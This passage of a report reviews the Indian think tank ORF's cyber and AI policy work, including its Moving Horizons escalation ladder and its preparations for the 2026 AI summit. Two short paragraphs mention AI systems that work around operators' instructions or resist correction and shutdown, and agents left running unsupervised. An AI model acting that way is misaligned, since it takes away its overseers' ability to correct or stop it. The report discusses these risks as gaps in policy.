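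Ray and Vats drew on public reports and interviews with security experts. BellTroX is a good example of the mercenaries they studied, but many of their other cases are not. They opened with a Chinese state-sponsored attack on India's identity database, a pro-Russian group's attack on Japanese government websites, and a breach of US government agencies through the software company SolarWinds. By their own definitions, these look more like the work of states and ideologically motivated volunteers. The paper shows that the Quad countries suffer many serious attacks, but not how many are by mercenaries. Ray and Vats conceded that better data was needed, and that the groups researchers know about tend to be the unsophisticated ones that get caught.

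They made four recommendations:

- The Quad should agree on a common classification of cyber mercenaries, so that governments can attach penalties to each type.
- Governments, companies and civil society groups should investigate the networks together.
- The four countries' intelligence agencies should adopt common guidelines for buying services from cyber mercenaries.
- The four countries should jointly pay ethical hackers who find flaws in government systems.

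The third recommendation, a code of conduct for hiring mercenaries, conflicts with the paper's call to stop a "thriving marketplace" because it would probably make the trade more respectable. Ray and Vats reasoned that governments short of skilled people would be tempted to hire mercenaries anyway, and that the other three countries had no tool as flexible as the American trade blacklist, which the United States had used against the Israeli spyware company NSO in 2021. They objected mainly to mercenaries who work for hostile states. A human rights group would more likely focus first on the people whose phones the spyware infects, whoever the client is.

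The centre's director returned to the subject with *Fixing Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Rajagopalan, 2024). She proposed cyber insurance, a confidential Quad index of threats and weaknesses, and regular contact between the four countries' military cyber agencies. Her figures came largely from the press and from security companies, which have an interest in making the threat look large. Some are inconsistent, since she gave 112,474 cyber incidents for the whole of India in 2023 but more than 429,000 against its financial institutions in the first half of that year. The proposals do not depend on the exact totals, but the figures are too unreliable to cite as a measure of the problem.

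In *Quad Vadis?*, also written for ORF, Scholz (2022) counted differences among the Quad's members and the rise of China as serious risks to the group's cyber partnership.

### The first AI papers

ORF's work on AI began with weapons. Its *Command And Ctrl* (2016) surveyed the international debate about lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Ray joined the Cyber Initiative from the Asia Society Policy Institute in Washington, and in December 2018 published *Beyond the 'Lethal' in Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Ray, 2018). Campaigners were then pressing for a ban, but Ray asked how middle powers, meaning states with regional weight but without the reach of the United States or China, could use such weapons. According to Digital Watch, she considered how the weapons could make the armed forces of India, South Korea, Indonesia and the Philippines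 more efficient, and who would be accountable for their use.

Much of this had to be forecasting. In *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, a 2020 essay in Seminar, Ray reported that no existing weapon was autonomous by Britain's definition. She also wrote that Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted a binding treaty to guarantee meaningful human control, while China opposed the use of autonomous weapons but not their development. In a commentary for the Indian Express, she argued that suppliers should have to prove they could protect the technology from theft and hacking.

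Ray's premise that countries like India would want these weapons has held up well. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, another Indian think tank, noted that governments are reluctant to restrict them because they are militarily useful. But seven years after Ray's paper, it was still proposing what India's position should be.

Ray's next AI paper, *Formulating AI norms*, turned from weapons to the values behind AI in general. Digital Watch reports that the paper drew five lessons from existing attempts to set norms for AI, and summarises ORF's view that writing such norms is a chance to reflect on which human values to give the technology. The paper extended the programme's older interest in cyber norms to AI, where voluntary principles were also easier to agree on than law. Binding rules have since followed, and by 2024 the centre was publishing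 commentary on the first international treaty on AI.

*Common but Different Futures*, the 2021 report on AI and climate change, made Ray's most original argument. It borrowed the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate diplomacy, which holds that every country must act, but those that have emitted the most and can afford the most must do more. Ray argued that AI was heading for the same inequality, with a few rich countries collecting most of the benefits while the emissions from training and running AI systems affected everyone. Ray warned that if developing countries stayed out of the debate, rich countries and their technology companies would write the rules.

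She had good evidence that AI was concentrated. Only two of the ten governments that the consultancy Oxford Insights rated most ready for AI in 2020 were outside North America and Europe, and the United States had most of the data centres run by the four big cloud companies she examined. But dividing the world into the West and the rest was too simple. ORF's *Artificial intelligence technologies have a climate cost*, a companion commentary, put three-quarters of the world's private AI investment, patents and publications in North America and East Asia.

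The evidence on emissions was thinner. Ray cited estimates that all information technology produced between 1.8% and 2.9% of global emissions, but nobody could say how much of that came from AI, so she used data centres as a partial substitute. One study she cited found that their energy use had risen by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while demand for computing soared. Efficiency had nearly kept pace with demand, which counts against her warning that more efficient machines simply lead people to use more energy. All these figures predate the boom in generative AI that followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

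Ray recommended that researchers collect detailed local data on AI's emissions. She wanted countries to adopt compatible standards, so that companies could not move data centres to "carbon havens" with lax rules. She also urged developing countries to explore applying the principle of differentiated responsibility to AI, though governments can't divide responsibility for emissions that nobody has measured. Those measurements were still lacking when India prepared to host an international AI summit in 2026. *People, planet, progress*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site written ahead of the summit, called for standard measures of AI's emissions and for countries to include them in their climate plans.

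Her broader point about inequality has since entered official discussion. Saurabh Garg, who helped prepare the summit, said on a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace podcast that he and his colleagues had focused on developing countries' lack of computing power and data. Many others had made the same case, so Ray deserves credit for seeing the issue early, but not for putting it on the agenda.

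By 2023 ORF was also writing about AI rules in India, when Pranjal Sharma, Anirban Sarma, Amoha Basrur and Prateek Tripathi published *AI Governance in India: Aspirations and Apprehensions*. Ray was still speaking for ORF in October 2022, when she discussed AI's hidden harm to the climate on India Development Review's *Is tech killing the planet?*, but she had left by September 2023.

### Rajagopalan's move to Australia

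Rajagopalan was still director of the CSST in February 2024. Later that year she left for ASPI, ORF's partner on the 2020 report, where she became a resident senior fellow. According to The Diplomat's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, her last column for the magazine, on nuclear security, appeared on 30 August. She wrote it with Patil, Ajaykumar and Tripathi, which suggests that she was still working with the centre that summer. The magazine listed her at ASPI by late November, so she most likely moved in the autumn.

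## The centre under Sameer Patil and its work on AI

Sameer Patil succeeded Rajagopalan as director of the CSST and runs it from ORF's Mumbai office. Like her, he once worked at the National Security Council Secretariat. He also worked at Gateway House, another Indian think tank, and published *Securing India in the Cyber Era* in 2022. ORF's profile *Sameer Patil* lists his subjects as technology and national security, counter-terrorism and regional security.

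Patil probably became director in the second half of 2024, when Rajagopalan left for Australia. The Org, an online staff directory, dates her new job to August, slightly earlier than her last magazine column suggests. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Sameer Suryakant Patil*, still listed him as director in July 2026. He sits on the Forum's council on cybersecurity. He also advises a partnership on responsible cyber behaviour at RUSI, a British defence institute, according to its profile, *Dr Sameer Patil*. This role continues ORF's connection with cyber norms.

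Patil treats China as India's main rival in technology. In articles listed by ORF, he warns about growing Chinese cyber-espionage against India and about the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of building networks and other digital infrastructure abroad. In another article he described Pakistan as China's proxy in cyber attacks on India. He favours closer work with other democracies. Aspen Digital's *Sameer Patil* reports that he has recently researched aligning the Quad countries' cyber rules, and that he advised an Indian MP on a bill to promote safer habits online. But he is wary of American technology companies, and once called Big Tech "the phony knight of democracy".

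### What *Moving Horizons* set out to fix

The centre's most ambitious work on AI, *Moving Horizons* (Saran, Nandi and Patil, 2024), came out in June 2024, around the time of the handover. Samir Saran, ORF's president, and Anulekha Nandi, then a fellow at the centre, wrote it with Patil. They proposed a way of regulating AI that governments could keep adjusting as the technology changed. They had in mind countries such as India, which want their own AI industry but have far less money and computing power than the United States or China.

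Saran and colleagues began with the concentration of data and computing power in a few American companies. These companies had collected years of material from their platforms' users, and newcomers had to rent computing power from them, which strengthened them further. Saran and colleagues contrasted this with the early internet, whose design let many organisations innovate at once. In their account, developing countries supply data to the companies that profit from AI and then have to follow rules written in Brussels, because the European Union's AI Act also applies to companies outside Europe.

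Liability was their second concern. If a system keeps learning from its users, its maker may not be able to foresee the harm it causes, and a court may struggle to attribute that harm to a product defect. The law could treat the system as an agent of whoever deploys it, but the deployer would then be held responsible, and Saran and colleagues expected few to accept that. Granting the system legal personhood would raise the question of whether it could own property or sign contracts.

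They illustrated the confusion with DABUS, an AI system that the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register as an inventor. Patent offices in the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Europe refused, but South Africa's accepted. The case concerns who owns an AI system's output, not who is liable when the system hurts someone. They confused the two questions again when they argued that Google complicates liability by not claiming ownership of what its AI generates. A company that does not claim ownership of its product's output can still be liable for selling an unsafe product.

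Their third complaint was that governments and companies had adopted ethical principles in place of law. The principles bind nobody, and some are hard to combine in practice, since protecting privacy can conflict with collecting data that represents everyone. Saran and colleagues faulted even the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, the first binding one, because it did not address who is liable for harm.

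The evidence for this is uneven. The argument about concentration draws on academic research into how the AI industry is organised. A section on "market perversions" covers both military AI and sex robots, and its figures on sex robots come from a website called Bedbible. The military material is more relevant, because companies outside the traditional defence industry were increasingly selling AI to armed forces, and Saran and colleagues asked whether civilian and military uses need different rules.

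### Four components and an escalation ladder

*Moving Horizons* combines two existing approaches. Responsive regulation, associated with the Australian scholar John Braithwaite, starts with persuasion and support and escalates to sanctions only when these fail. Risk-based regulation varies in strictness with the likelihood and severity of harm. Saran and colleagues turned them into four components:

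1. Regulators work out what the problem is, whom it affects and which government department should handle it. They need the capacity to revise these answers as AI changes.
2. They map the risks, including causes, effects and severity, and use the map to assign liability among the companies involved.
3. Governments, businesses, users and academics agree on standards and reporting benchmarks, so that a company can show what it has done to reduce harm. They revise the standards as the technology improves.
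4. Regulators set out how they will escalate if a company does not fix a problem.

The ladder in the fourth component has four stages. A company first regulates itself. If that fails, an industry or professional body steps in, followed by a government regulator. The last resort is to shut the system down. Saran and colleagues called this "networked escalation" because each stage brings in another organisation. The idea suits countries with small regulators facing very large foreign companies. Saran and colleagues expected companies to cooperate early if the threat of escalation was credible.

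They added a three-stage process for releasing new systems, modelled on the testing of COVID-19 vaccines. Developers would first try a system in a sandbox, a controlled setting where mistakes do little damage, then test it at the scale of a population, and only then sell it. Saran had already proposed this sequence in January 2024 with Flavia Alves and Vera Songwe. Once a system was in use, auditors would check it yearly or at other regular intervals, much as they check a company's accounts.

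A hypothetical example, not taken from *Moving Horizons*, shows how the parts might fit together. Suppose an Indian bank builds a credit-scoring tool on a model imported from the United States. Officials identify unfair refusals as the main danger and bring in the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks. They find that the tool could give women lower scores because past lending records contain fewer of them. They then divide responsibility among the American developer, the Indian firm that adapted the model and the bank. Finally, a standard requires the bank to compare how often the tool rejects men and women with similar finances.

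The bank tries the tool on old applications in a sandbox, then on a large number of new ones, and then launches it. A year later, an audit finds that the tool refuses creditworthy women too often. The bank gets the first chance to correct it. If the bank does nothing, a banking association presses it to act, then the Reserve Bank orders changes and finally makes it withdraw the tool. No one in India ever gains much power over the American developer, although the fault may lie in its model.

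### Gaps in the proposal

Even in this simple case, officials would have to make up most of the rules that matter. Saran and colleagues don't say how large a gap between men and women is too large, or how long the bank has to close it. They name no regulator, referring only to existing government bodies "aligned to the issue", and they don't say who decides to move up a rung. The bank has little reason to report itself, and its association may be slow to discipline a member.

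Combining the two approaches creates a further difficulty, because responsive regulation escalates according to how a company behaves, whereas risk-based regulation considers from the start how dangerous the product is. A cooperative company can still build something very dangerous. Saran and colleagues wrote that the ladder depends on the severity of the risk, yet the only starting point they described was self-regulation. That is a sensible starting point for a faulty chatbot but a poor one for a system whose first failure could kill people. They could fix this fairly easily by starting high-risk systems on a higher rung.

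The vaccine comparison is also incomplete. Vaccine trials used consenting volunteers, and a drug regulator judged the results before the public got the product. People applying for loans during "population-scale testing" would be real applicants rather than volunteers, and some would lose loans. A developer can also change an AI model after approval, so one set of trials establishes less about a model than about a vaccine. Above all, the release process needs an official gatekeeper at the start, but the government becomes involved only at the third rung of the ladder.

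Saran and colleagues offered their framework as a template for many countries, so they could reasonably leave the regulator unnamed. The AI governance guidelines that India's information technology ministry published in November 2025 are more specific about institutions than *Moving Horizons*. They favour existing laws and voluntary measures over a new AI statute, an approach close to the lower rungs of ORF's ladder, though voluntary measures still depend on someone noticing when they fail. The guidelines also propose a governance group to coordinate ministries, an AI Safety Institute to give technical advice, and liability that varies with a company's role, the risk and the care it took.

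### How the centre treats AI safety

Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Nandi discussed it in a 2024 article that ORF lists as "AI alignment as responsible innovation". Responsible innovation is an older idea from science policy that developers should anticipate a technology's effects and consult the people it will affect while there is still time to change it. In this view, alignment is both a technical problem inside the model and a question of how companies and governments run the development process.

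*Moving Horizons* takes much the same view. The dangers it covers are mainly bias, false or toxic output, concentrated markets and unclear liability. Its discussion of increasingly autonomous systems is mostly about who owns their inventions. It does not consider an AI system that works around its operators' instructions or resists correction. The top rung of the ladder depends on someone always being able to turn the system off, which is a safe assumption for a bank's scoring tool but much less so for software agents that act on many computers at once.

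Prateek Tripathi, a physicist by training, took up a more technical subject in December 2025, when he wrote about weight-sparse transformers. These are language models in which researchers set most of the internal connections to zero to make the model's workings easier to trace. An ordinary model is so densely connected that even its developers struggle to explain a particular answer, which is also why the liability problem in *Moving Horizons* is so hard.

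The centre's other safety work is closer to its older interest in weapons and nuclear plants. Tripathi covers defence uses of AI, according to ORF's profile *Prateek Tripathi*. Pranoy Jainendran, whom ORF lists as a research assistant at the centre, wrote in December 2025 about Project Maven, the American military's programme that uses AI to analyse battlefield images and other data. Jainendran could draw lessons from a system already in use, which Ray could not do in 2018.

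Shravishtha Ajaykumar has written about the ethics and difficulties of using AI in nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage. This work follows from her main field, which ORF's *Recent Updates* describes as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security and its overlap with AI and data.

### DeepSeek and dependence on foreign AI

ORF's topic page *Artificial Intelligence* listed 314 items by mid-January 2026, including translations into Indian languages. Tripathi, Jainendran and Nandi wrote ten of the latest 28 items, which spanned two months. Some of the ten were translations of the same article, and their subjects ranged from American competition with China to election campaigns.

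In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a powerful model that was available to download and cost users far less than its American rivals. The release was directly relevant to the diagnosis in *Moving Horizons*. Saran and colleagues had pointed to open models as one of the few "green shoots" in 2024. In another ORF report, *Global AI's 'DeepSeek Moment'*, Batra (2025) saw a major change in who could afford advanced AI and asked how countries like India could respond.

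Nandi and Balasubramani (2025), in *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation*, were more worried. They put DeepSeek's success in the context of China's military strength, manufacturing and international institutions, and argued that it had turned commercial competition in AI into a matter of national and economic security. In their view, this distorted markets, gave governments more reason to seek technological sovereignty (control over the technology they depend on), and created new kinds of dependency.

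Both readings can be right. An Indian company that downloads a Chinese model no longer has to pay an American supplier for every answer, and its copy is hard to take away. But it still relies on DeepSeek for the next version and needs chips to run the one it has. Open models reduce one part of the concentration that *Moving Horizons* described but do little to ease the shortage of computing power.

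The centre has looked for a part of the chip supply chain that India could realistically enter. In 2024 Amoha Basrur, whom ORF describes as a junior fellow at the centre, wrote about using India's chemical industry to help build a semiconductor sector. Chip factories need large amounts of very pure chemicals, and supplying them is a more modest aim than making the most advanced processors. In December 2025 Saran argued in a commentary that India's AI opportunity lies beyond both chips and data centres.

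### The AI Impact Summit

India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits in New Delhi in February 2026. The first, in Britain in 2023, had focused on safety, while India emphasised what AI could do for development. ORF and its partners held 22 preparatory events between August 2025 and January 2026, in places including Cairo and Menlo Park, California. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) collects the results.

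They mainly advised India to use AI across its huge home market and export what succeeds, "rather than competing in a frontier model race it need not win". They also wanted middle powers such as India, Australia, Japan, Brazil and South Africa to cooperate, because the United States controls the most advanced computing and China controls much of the supply of critical minerals. ORF had made a similar case with its Australian partner in 2020.

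Indian think tanks disagree about whether India can safely stay out of the race. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* (2026) argued that the country's focus on social inclusion and economic change was too narrow, and that it also had to pursue sovereignty, science and security. ORF's approach is cheaper and could help people sooner, but it is riskier if foreign suppliers raise prices or cut off access, the danger Nandi and Balasubramani had described three months earlier. A partial answer suggested at one of the preparatory events was for India to build data centres before chip factories, although the data centres would be of little use without foreign chips.

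Yadav and colleagues reported support for regulatory sandboxes and for rules that vary by use, along with warnings against copying another country's laws wholesale. These views fit *Moving Horizons*. So does *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, which called for voluntary mechanisms with accountability attached. Participants at ORF's events said that no universal "gold standards" for AI safety existed, which explains why they preferred testing each use separately. The standards that ORF's ladder depends on were therefore still missing a year and a half after the centre proposed the ladder.

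The event closest to the centre's expertise took place in Geneva on 14 January 2026, with Carnegie India and India's mission to the UN. It covered how attackers and defenders could use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Speakers discussed how a weakness in one agent could spread to connected agents, and the risk from agents that their owners had abandoned but left running. Abandoned agents are a difficult case for *Moving Horizons*, because self-regulation requires a company that still monitors its systems.

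The centre was only one of the ORF teams involved in the summit. Yadav and Heyes work for ORF Middle East, and Anirban Sarma directs ORF's Centre for Digital Societies. Basu Chandola, an ORF associate fellow who works on digital regulation, had the most direct role. According to ORF's profile *Basu Chandola*, he was seconded to the government's summit secretariat and helped to draft and negotiate the work on human capital. The centre's own contributions included articles by Nandi and Tripathi before the summit. Both also contributed to *Brave New World*, a joint publication with Sarma, Yadav and their colleague Sauradeep Bag that appeared a week before the summit opened.

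### The centre's staff

ORF's staff directory lists nine people at the centre, and their fields include much besides AI. The subjects below come from ORF's descriptions of them or, for Awasthi, Bag and Jainendran, from their publications.

| Name | Post | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Sameer Patil | Director | Cyber security, national security, counter-terrorism |
| Soumya Awasthi | Fellow | Terrorism, including the dark web and online recruitment |
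| Chaitanya Giri | Fellow | India's space sector |
| Shravishtha Ajaykumar | Associate fellow | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security |
| Sauradeep Bag | Associate fellow | Financial technology, AI in finance |
| Prateek Tripathi | Associate fellow | Quantum technology, AI in defence, nuclear energy |
| Amoha Basrur | Junior fellow | Governance of emerging technologies |
| Ishita Deshmukh | Research assistant | AI and national security, national AI strategies |
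| Pranoy Jainendran | Research assistant | AI in warfare and elections |

ORF now describes Nandi as a former fellow. She wrote much of the centre's work on AI governance, which is not a main subject for any of the remaining fellows. Deshmukh, whose background is in neuroscience, is the closest the centre has to a full-time AI specialist. According to her ORF profile, she studies how AI is changing state power and where current technical approaches fall short.

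Other parts of ORF may take on some of this work. Tanusha Tyagi, who writes on AI governance and data protection, belongs to the Centre for Digital Societies, according to ORF's profile *Tanusha Tyagi*. In its job notice *Associate Fellow and Program Manager*, ORF also sought someone to help run a "Technology Vertical" in New Delhi, covering AI, data governance and international technology partnerships.
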